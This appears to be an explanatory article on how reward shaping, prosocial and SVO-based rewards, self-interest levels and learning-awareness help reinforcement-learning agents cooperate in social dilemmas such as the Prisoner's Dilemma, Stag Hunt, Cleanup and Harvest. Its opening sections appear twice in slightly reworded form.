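# Reward shaping and learning-awareness: two routes to cooperation in mixed-motive games

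## Why selfish learners end up defecting, and two places to intervene

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Most dealings between people, firms or states are like this, because the parties can gain by working together and each can also gain at the others' expense. The category excludes games of pure conflict, such as chess, and purely shared tasks, such as two people carrying a sofa upstairs. Machine-learning researchers often call mixed-motive games general-sum games, and study them because software agents that learn by trial and error, each from its own rewards, tend to settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off than if they had cooperated.

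The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent and its co-player (any other agent in the game, friendly or hostile) choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the co-player's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets 2 more by defecting against a cooperator and 1 more by defecting against a defector, so a selfish player defects either way. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A mixed-motive game is a social dilemma if each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. In their survey *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024) separate two motives for defecting in such games: greed, when exploiting a cooperator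 beats cooperating with one (here 5 vs. 3), and fear, when defecting against a defector beats cooperating with one (1 vs. 0). Either motive is enough to make a dilemma, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to defection and collect 5.

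### What a learner does with this game

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. A policy-gradient method changes the policy in small steps, in a direction that raises the expected return. The agent usually cannot calculate that direction, so it estimates it from play. It makes an action more likely if the action turned out better than the agent's average in that situation, and less likely if worse. This difference is called the action's advantage.

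Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives the agent an expected payoff of

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

The gradient of this payoff with respect to p, the rate at which the payoff changes as the agent cooperates more, is −(1 + q). Because q is a probability, the gradient always lies between −1 and −2. It is therefore negative wherever the agent starts and whatever the co-player does, and the gradient pushes the agent towards defection more strongly when the co-player cooperates more.

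Suppose two such learners each start out cooperating with probability 0.5. Cooperating gives an average payoff of 1.5 and defecting gives 3, against an overall average of 2.25, so the advantages are −0.75 and +0.75. The gradient is −1.5. If each learner moves by a tenth of its gradient, each cooperates with probability 0.35 after one step. If only one had moved, its payoff would have risen from 2.25 to about 2.48. Because both moved, each gets about 1.93 instead. After three more steps, both always defect and each gets 1.

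Each of those steps was correct, given what the co-player was doing at the time, but the agent's gradient omits two things. The first is the effect on the co-player, whose payoff rises by 4 − q for each unit of p. That gain is at least 3, while the agent's own loss is at most 2. The second is that q is also changing.

### Repetition makes cooperation possible, not likely

Real interactions are seldom one-off. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what happened before. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.

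Against tit-for-tat, a player effectively has three options. With γ = 0.9, cooperating forever yields 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting forever yields 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. Alternating between defecting and cooperating yields 5 every second round, for a total of about 26.3. Cooperation is therefore the best reply, and two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, this holds for any discount factor of at least two thirds. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) make the same argument in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* for a version in which exploiting a cooperator yields 4.

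The argument needs an open-ended future. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. When the future is open-ended, folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that leaves each of them better off than it could guarantee by itself (here, 1 per round). There are therefore infinitely many equilibria, but as Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note, repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because cooperating with a player who always defects only lowers a player's own payoff.

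Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, call cooperative equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" by selfish reward maximisation, and the payoff formula suggests why. Cooperating in one round lowers the agent's payoff by 1 + q. The agent can recover this loss only if cooperating makes the co-player more cooperative in the next round, when each unit of q adds 4 − p to the agent's payoff. Suppose the co-player looks only at the agent's last move, the agent cooperates at a constant rate, and cooperating rather than defecting raises the co-player's chance of cooperating next time by r. Cooperating then raises the agent's total discounted payoff only if γ·r·(4 − p) exceeds 1 + q. With both players cooperating half the time and γ = 0.9, r must be above 0.48.

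A randomly initialised co-player is unlikely to meet this condition. It would have to be 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a friendly move than after a hostile one, before it had learned to reciprocate. The co-player is also learning. Because its partner does not reciprocate yet, its gradient favours defection, and any reciprocity it had by chance tends to disappear.

Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) report that randomly initialised agents in the infinitely repeated game learn to defect with high probability. This happens even when the agents follow the exact gradient of their return, so noisy gradient estimates are not the cause. Language models trained to maximise their own return also become greedy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025)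 treats these models as exploiters that a cooperative agent should guard against.

Still, plain selfish learning can reach cooperation in a small game with one round of memory, though not reliably. Babes and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for 40,000 rounds each. Q-learners are agents that keep a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the last 5,000 rounds, the 25th percentile of average reward was about 1.5, not far above mutual defection, but the two higher percentiles they report were about 2.8 and 2.9, close to full cooperation. Their game had a smaller temptation to defect, and their learners chose a random action one time in ten.

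### The reward and the learning rule

If a designer wants a better outcome but cannot change the game itself, the two obvious places to intervene are the reward an agent is trained on and the learning rule that turns reward into behaviour.

The first route adds an intrinsic reward, chosen by the designer, to the extrinsic reward, which is the payoff from the game. The training reward is prosocial if it gives positive weight to other agents' extrinsic rewards. A prosocial reward restores some or all of the missing 4 − q to the agent's gradient, and can do so even if the players meet only once. Researchers train the agent on this combined reward but still evaluate it on extrinsic reward.

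Willis and colleagues argue that it may be irrational for a self-interested party to adopt an intrinsic motive that ignores its own payoff. They therefore consider the approach unsuitable for a group of independent agents. I would put little weight on this objection where one designer trains every agent, since that designer presumably cares about the agents' total payoff.

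## Why selfish learners end up defecting, and two places to intervene

In a mixed-motive game, the players can gain by working together, but each can also gain at the others' expense. Most dealings between people, firms or states are like this. They differ from chess, where whatever one side wins the other loses, and from carrying a sofa up the stairs, where both people succeed or fail together. Machine-learning researchers often call mixed-motive games general-sum games, and study them because software agents that learn by trial and error, each from its own rewards, tend to settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

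The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent and its co-player (any other agent in the game, friendly or hostile) simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoff, and the game is symmetric.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so a selfish player defects either way. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3. A mixed-motive game is a social dilemma if each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo et al., 2024), a survey of the field, separates two motives for defecting in such games. Greed is a motive when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (here 5 rather than 3), and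 fear is a motive when defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one (1 rather than 0). Either motive is enough to create a dilemma, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff to 5 by defecting alone.

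### What a learner does with this game

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. A policy-gradient method changes the policy in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return. The agent usually cannot calculate that direction, so it estimates it from play, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent's average in that situation and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference from that average is called the action's advantage.

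Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives the agent an expected payoff of

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

The gradient of this payoff with respect to p, the rate at which the payoff changes as the agent cooperates more, is −(1 + q). Because q is a probability, the gradient is always between −1 and −2, wherever the agent starts and whatever the co-player does. The more the co-player cooperates, the more strongly the gradient pushes the agent towards defection.

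Two such learners each start by cooperating with probability 0.5. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, against an overall average of 2.25, so the advantages are −0.75 and +0.75. The gradient of each learner's payoff with respect to its probability of cooperating is −1.5. If each learner moves by a tenth of its gradient, that probability falls to 0.35 after one step. If only one had moved, its payoff would have risen from 2.25 to about 2.48, but because both moved, each now gets about 1.93. After three more steps, both always defect and get a payoff of 1.

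Each of those steps was correct given what the co-player was doing at the time, but the agent's gradient omits two things. The first is the effect on the co-player, whose payoff rises by 4 − q for each unit of p. That gain is at least 3, so it always exceeds the agent's own loss, which is at most 2. The second is that q is changing too.

### Playing the game again and again

Real interactions are seldom one-off, and when the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what happened before. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.

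Against tit-for-tat, a player has, in effect, three options. With γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting forever brings 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. Alternating between defecting and cooperating brings 5 every second round, for a total of about 26.3. Cooperation is therefore the best reply, and two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, that holds for any discount factor of at least two thirds. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) make the same argument in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* for a version in which exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 4.

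The argument holds only if the game has no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. But open-ended games have too many equilibria. The folk theorems, a family of results in game theory, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that leaves each of them better off than it could guarantee by itself (here, 1 per round). Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with one who always defects just loses a point each time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) observe in their work on social dilemmas that repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones.

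Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, call the cooperative equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" by selfish reward maximisation, and the payoff formula helps explain why. Cooperating today lowers the agent's payoff by 1 + q. The agent gains overall only if cooperating also makes the co-player more cooperative tomorrow, when each unit of q adds 4 − p to the agent's payoff. Suppose the co-player looks only at the agent's last move, the agent cooperates at a constant rate, and cooperating rather than defecting raises the co-player's chance of cooperating next time by r. Cooperating is then better for the agent only if γ·r·(4 − p) exceeds 1 + q. With both players cooperating half the time and γ = 0.9, r must be above 0.48.

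A randomly initialised co-player is unlikely to meet this condition. It would have to be 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a friendly move than after a hostile one, before any training had taught it to reciprocate. The co-player is also learning. Because its partner does not reciprocate yet, its own gradient pushes it towards defection, and any reciprocity it had by chance tends to disappear.

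Experiments mostly confirm that selfish learners end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) report that randomly initialised agents in the infinitely repeated game learn to defect with high probability. This happens even when they follow the exact gradient of their return, so noisy gradient estimates are not the cause. Language models trained to maximise their own return also become greedy, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as exploiters that a cooperative agent has to withstand.

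Selfish learners do sometimes learn to cooperate, however. Babes and colleagues ran 1,000 pairings of two Q-learners for 40,000 rounds each. Q-learners keep a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the last 5,000 rounds, the 25th percentile of average reward was about 1.5, not far above mutual defection, but the two higher percentiles they give were about 2.8 and 2.9, close to full cooperation. Their game had a smaller temptation to defect, and their learners made a random move one time in ten. So plain selfish learning can reach cooperation in a small game with one round of memory, but it does not do so reliably.

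### The reward and the learning rule

A designer who wants a better outcome but cannot change the game has two obvious options: change the reward an agent learns from, or change the learning rule that turns reward into behaviour.

The first route adds an intrinsic reward, chosen by the designer, to the extrinsic reward, which is the payoff from the game itself. A training reward is prosocial if it includes other agents' extrinsic rewards with a positive weight. It restores all or part of the missing 4 − q to the agent's gradient, and can do so even if the players meet only once. Researchers still evaluate the trained agent on extrinsic reward.

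Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested party may have no good reason to give its agent such motives, which in their view makes the approach unsuitable for a group of independent agents. The objection is weak when one designer trains every agent and cares about their total reward, but it seems hard to answer when each agent has a different owner.

The second route leaves the reward unchanged. A naive learner, like both learners in the worked example, improves its own return while treating its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues write its update as a step of δ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²), where θ¹ and θ² are the parameters of the two policies, V¹ is the first agent's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient is taken in θ¹ only, with θ² held constant. A learning-aware agent's training takes into account that its behaviour changes what its co-players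 learn. The agent is just as selfish, but a policy that lowers its return now can be worth adopting if the co-player becomes more cooperative after its next few updates. Meulemans and colleagues enlarge the agent's environment to include the other agents' learning, so that one long episode for the learning-aware agent spans many ordinary episodes of play.

This route needs repeated play. In the one-shot game, the co-player's gradient is −(1 + p), which is negative whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot teach the co-player to cooperate. If the game repeats and the co-player can react to the past, the agent can make cooperating the co-player's best way to raise its own return. The definition does not require the agent to share the gains, so it may use extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the agent keeps most of the gain.

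### What "shaping" means

The word "shaping" turns up all over this literature and causes a fair amount of confusion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up training, typically where the real reward comes late, as when a football-playing agent gets credit only after a goal. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extras and neglects the football. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for each move from a state s to a state s′ the amount

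F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Later penalties cancel the bonus an agent receives for entering a state. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the state is the outcome of the last round, mutual cooperation has a potential of 10, every other outcome has a potential of zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering mutual cooperation then adds 9 to the agent's reward. Staying there subtracts 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9. Leaving in the next round subtracts 10, which is also 9 after discounting. Either way, the bonus and penalties sum to zero over the whole game, so the agent's best policy doesn't change.

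Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of added reward guarantees this across all environments. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the corresponding result for several players in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but any other form of shaping may change them.

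That guarantee is a drawback for anyone trying to resolve a social dilemma. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single state, so a potential adds the same amount to cooperating and to defecting, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Prosocial shaping is meant to change the game the agents are playing. Researchers on cooperation usually use "reward shaping" to mean this, or more broadly any change to the training reward that aims at cooperation.

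The contrast is less sharp in repeated games, where a good equilibrium already exists and the learners only need to find it. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential-based shaping changes how agents explore, which can change the equilibrium they reach. Babes and colleagues used it for this purpose, with potentials calculated from a cooperative equilibrium. But the theorems do not guarantee that shaping will lead learners toward the good equilibrium. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about potentials that change during training, where the proof shows that the optimal policy is preserved but does not establish the direction or size of the effect on learning.

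"Opponent shaping" means steering a co-player's learning through one's own behaviour. Unlike reward shaping, it does not imply changing anyone's reward function. Foerster and colleagues say they use "opponents" for convenience to cover any other agent, hostile or not. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the term to language models, and one variant it tests adds reward shaping by making the shaper's own reward the sum of both players' payoffs.

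Surveys divide the field in roughly this way, under other names. Mu and colleagues distinguish the view of a planner, who designs rewards to raise total welfare, from that of a participant, who tries to play well against unknown opponents. They place social preferences and payments between agents under the planner, and tit-for-tat-like policies and opponent shaping under the participant. An older survey, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), similarly separates policies that reciprocate from incentives added to the external reward. The match with the two routes is imperfect. One tit-for-tat method on the participant's side first trains its cooperative policies by reward shaping, and the planner's side includes agents that learn to pay one another and account for how the payments change the recipients' behaviour.

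## Caring about the co-player's reward: prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest kind of prosocial reward is a weighted average. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train agents on

(1 − a) × own reward + a × co-player's reward.

An agent with a = 0 is selfish, an agent with a = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, and an agent with a = 1 ignores its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly use values of 0.5 or below. At these values, the agent gives up reward only if the co-player gains more than the agent loses. Above 0.5, the agent may give up more than the co-player gains, which lowers the total reward.

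In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1 for any value of a, because both players get the same reward. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5a, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection when a exceeds 0.2. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 5(1 − a), which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when a exceeds 0.4. The gradient changes from −(1 + q) for a selfish agent to 5a − 1 − q, which gives the same two thresholds at q = 0 and q = 1.

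Above 0.4, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the co-player does. Two agents above this threshold learn to cooperate wherever they start.

When a is between 0.2 and 0.4, fear no longer gives the agent a reason to defect, but greed still does. With a = 0.3, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.5 and cooperating is worth 3, while against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 1. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worst for both. In its stable equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. If two learners both have a = 0.3, the gap between their probabilities of cooperating grows with each step, so whichever was slightly more cooperative at the start ends up with a reward of 0 in the original game, and the other with 5.

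### The Stag Hunt

Prosocial rewards produce cooperation more easily in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3 | 2 |

In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is the best reply to a stag hunter, so agents hunt hare out of fear of hunting stag alone, not out of greed. It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Selfish agents can therefore settle on the best outcome, but whether they do depends on what they expect of each other.

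Suppose an agent believes its co-player will hunt stag with probability p. For a selfish agent, hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so it hunts stag only if p is above 2/3. For an agent that maximises the average of the two rewards (a = 0.5), an outcome with one stag hunter and one hare hunter is worth 1.5. Hunting stag is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hunting hare is worth 1.5p + 2(1 − p), so the agent hunts stag if p is above 1/6. In general, the threshold for these payoffs is (2 − 3a)/3. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any game of this type, raising either player's a enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both players end up hunting stag.

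Their proof matters because it applies when a designer controls only one of the agents. Suppose a prosocial agent with a = 0.5 meets a selfish one, and both start with p = 0.5. After each round, each agent moves its belief a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen. At first, the prosocial agent hunts stag and the selfish agent hunts hare. After four rounds, the selfish agent's belief has risen to 0.67, just above its threshold, while the prosocial agent's has fallen to 0.33, still well above 1/6. Both hunt stag from the fifth round on. The prosocial agent earns 0 in each of the first four rounds, when it could have earned 2 by hunting hare, but it makes up the loss by the end of the eighth. Two selfish agents with the same starting beliefs would hunt hare forever.

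### What happened when one agent was prosocial

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested this in a Stag Hunt where a joint hunt paid 2 and a hare paid 1 whatever the co-player did. They varied the penalty for hunting alone and trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, with a set to 0 (selfish) or 0.5 (prosocial). Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty for hunting alone was large. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. The threshold formula may explain this, since a = 0.5 exactly halves the threshold with these payoffs. If a lone hunter gets −8, for example, a selfish agent needs to assign a probability of 0.9 to the co-player hunting, and a prosocial agent still needs 0.45.

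One agent has less influence in a larger group. In groups of five where each agent chose a single action to play against all its neighbours, a prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly improved the group's chances, but when everyone played everyone, a single agent could do little. In the weak-link game, where five players choose how much effort to put in and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. This is probably because extra effort helps the others only when it comes from the one player making the least effort. Extra effort from anyone else only lowers that player's own payoff, so a prosocial reward gives no incentive for it.

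The remaining games were closer to video games, and the agents learned them from images of the board or screen:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid can pick plants for 1 point each or step onto a stag together for 5 each. An agent that steps onto the stag alone loses points.
- In Harvest (a different game from the apple-picking one of the same name), an agent can grab a young plant for 1 point or leave it to ripen, after which picking it gives both players 2.
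- In Escalation, agents score for each step they take together along a lit path. Whoever breaks off costs the other a penalty that grows with the length of the run. A version built on the Atari game Pong rewards long rallies in the same way.

Prosocial rewards generally helped, but the effect of having a single prosocial agent depended on details of the game unrelated to its equilibria. One prosocial agent helped in Harvest, where an agent that leaves plants alone gives its partner many chances to find ripe ones. It did little in Markov Stag Hunt, because the stag chases the nearest agent. While that agent is still moving at random, it repeatedly meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it, whether or not the agent is prosocial.

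None of this carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosocial stag hunter leads its partner to hunt stag because that is the partner's best reply, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply to cooperation is to defect. A lone prosocial agent with a = 0.5 therefore gets 0 while its co-player gets 5. Its training reward is then 2.5, which is more than the 1 it would receive for mutual defection, so it never learns to stop cooperating. It would have earned more extrinsic reward by being selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation and suggest conditionally cooperative strategies for such games. They also warn that a prosocial reward can slow learning where an agent has little influence on what others earn, because most of the variation in its reward is then unrelated to its own actions.

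### Social Value Orientation and mixed populations

If one designer trains all the agents, exploitation by outsiders is less of a worry, and the designer can choose a different degree of prosociality for each agent. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Social Value Orientation (SVO), a measure from social psychology that describes how someone would like rewards to fall between themselves and others. They express it as an angle, where 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° is an equal split and 90° means that the others get everything. The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and the agent's training reward is

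own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|,

where w sets how much the preference counts.

Penalising an agent for deviating from a target angle differs from giving it a weighted average of the rewards, although the same label covers both. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), for instance, uses the angle to set the weights in a sum of rewards. The difference matters because the angle ignores the size of the rewards. Mutual defection at 1 each and mutual cooperation at 3 each are both at 45°, so an agent with a 45° target receives no penalty for mutual defection. A large enough penalty weight w stops it from exploiting a cooperator, but if it cooperates with a defector, it loses a point and is penalised as well. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes something like a Stag Hunt. With a 90° target, cooperation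 becomes dominant once the penalty for a 45° deviation exceeds 2.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back as long as others remain nearby, but a patch never regrows after an agent eats its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing directly. The table gives the average total reward for each type of population, and an equality score that is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

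| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target did barely better than selfish ones, as the arithmetic for the Prisoner's Dilemma would suggest. The pure altruists collected a lot of reward but distributed it unequally. Each preferred that others get the apples, but someone had to eat them, so a few agents specialised in eating while the rest looked after the commons. Total reward doesn't reflect this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. These were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and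 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

They credit the diversity of the mixed populations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from the uniform ones in their average as well as their spread. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant. A safer reading is that strong but incomplete altruism worked well. On the scale that *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) takes from psychology, anything above about 57° counts as altruistic rather than prosocial, so 75° is a demanding target. That study assigned angles to language-model players by prompt, and it suggests that the models may already lean prosocial in a way that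 such prompts cannot fully override.

A later comparison has the same problem. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) trained groups of five and searched for the best SVO settings. In Cleanup, a mixed group averaging 75° earned much more than the best uniform group, but the uniform group's angle was 30°, so the groups differed in average angle as well as in mix. In the paper's version of Harvest, the best average for a mixed group was only 15°, and SVO had no substantial advantage over most other methods, including selfish learning. An angle tuned on one game would therefore have been a poor choice for the other.

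The two studies also disagree about specialists. McKee and colleagues think an agent that does the same job in every group it joins has failed to learn a general policy. Xiang and colleagues attribute the success of their best Cleanup group to its clear roles, in which three agents mostly cleaned and two mostly ate. But their groups had fixed members, so a specialist never had to play with four others that did the same job.

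### Where does the extra reward come from?

Willis and colleagues complain that reward shaping is often used without explaining where the additional reward comes from. The lone prosocial agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. When it cooperates with a defector, the two players score 5 points in total in the game, but their training rewards add up to 7.5. The extra 2.5 points exist only in the training program, and the agent's owner cannot use them.

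Alternatively, the players can sign a binding contract before the game to hand over part of what they actually earn. In the simplest version, each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *symmetrical self-interest level* of a game is the largest s at which cooperation is dominant for every player. The higher this level, the smaller the transfer needed to remove the dilemma.

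With two players, this is the prosocial formula with a = 1 − s, so the level for the running example is 0.6. If each player hands over slightly more than 40% of its reward, cooperation is dominant. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each player gets 3, instead of the 1 it would get without a contract. The incentive to cooperate now comes out of the co-player's reward, and a selfish player can have good reason to sign. Willis and colleagues compute a level of 0.75 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of only 4.

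The level can fall quickly as the group grows. In one of their extensions of that game to n players, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the others 3, divided equally among them. The level is then 3/(n + 2), or 0.25 for ten players and about 0.03 for a hundred. Sharing rewards equally with everyone can also make players give away more than they need to. Suppose three players sit in a circle and each one's cooperation gives 3 to the next player only. With equal sharing, a cooperator gets back (1 − s)/2 of that 3, so the players can keep at most 60% of their rewards. If each player shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, the cooperator gets back 1 − s of the 3, and the players can keep 75%. Willis and colleagues call the highest level that such targeted transfers can achieve the *general self-interest level*, and give an algorithm that finds it.

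The contracts need a currency that everyone values equally and a way to enforce the promise. Self-interested players also may not choose the contract with the highest total reward. In the running example, suppose only one player promises 30% of its reward and then defects. The co-player gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the first player keeps 3.5. Both get more than they would under mutual defection, but the first player also gets more than the 3 it would get under mutual cooperation, and the total is 5 instead of 6. Willis and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in Chicken, where a player who expects its co-player to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign a contract.

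For games too complex to solve by hand, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the level by training agents. They start with agents that have learned to be selfish, lower s in stages, and look for the largest s at which the group's total reward is close to the best it reaches. With seven agents, they put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, a relative of HarvestPatch, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent still weighs its own apple about 2.5 times as heavily as any one co-player's. The threshold can be sharp. In Commons Harvest, total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. These figures depend on the learning algorithm and come from only five training runs per setting, so they are estimates for these learners rather than exact properties of the games.

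To check the estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new agents, and those trained at the self-interest level did better than those that shared all rewards equally. The researchers suggest that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions led to reward when it keeps a larger share of its own reward. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's warning about noisy rewards. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma, although its rules made it look like one. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone makes more of them grow, so even a selfish agent gets more reward in the long run by eating them.

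All these methods, apart from the prompted language models, assume access to the other agents' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues drop that assumption. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to its co-players' observations and actions and uses the estimates in place of their actual rewards. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must pull a costly lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where the reward estimates were poorest, agents that saw the true rewards earned more in total, though almost all of the extra reward went to one agent. The main experiments rewarded every agent for the same events. If agents are rewarded for different events, the model estimates only what the observer would have earned in the other agent's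 place.

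## Disliking unequal rewards: inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

Prosocial rewards can raise a group's total reward while leaving some members with nothing. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Cleanup on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's. They never found a solution in which the group earned more than 20 points and every agent earned more than zero. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a similar split among four agents trained on the collective reward, where one learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned.

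Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tried a different intrinsic reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. It penalises an agent when its rewards differ from those of its co-players. They adapted it from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having less than others and, usually less strongly, having more.

### The two games

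Both games put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it and gets 1 point for every apple it eats. It can also fire a fining beam, which takes 50 points from any agent it hits and 1 point from the shooter.

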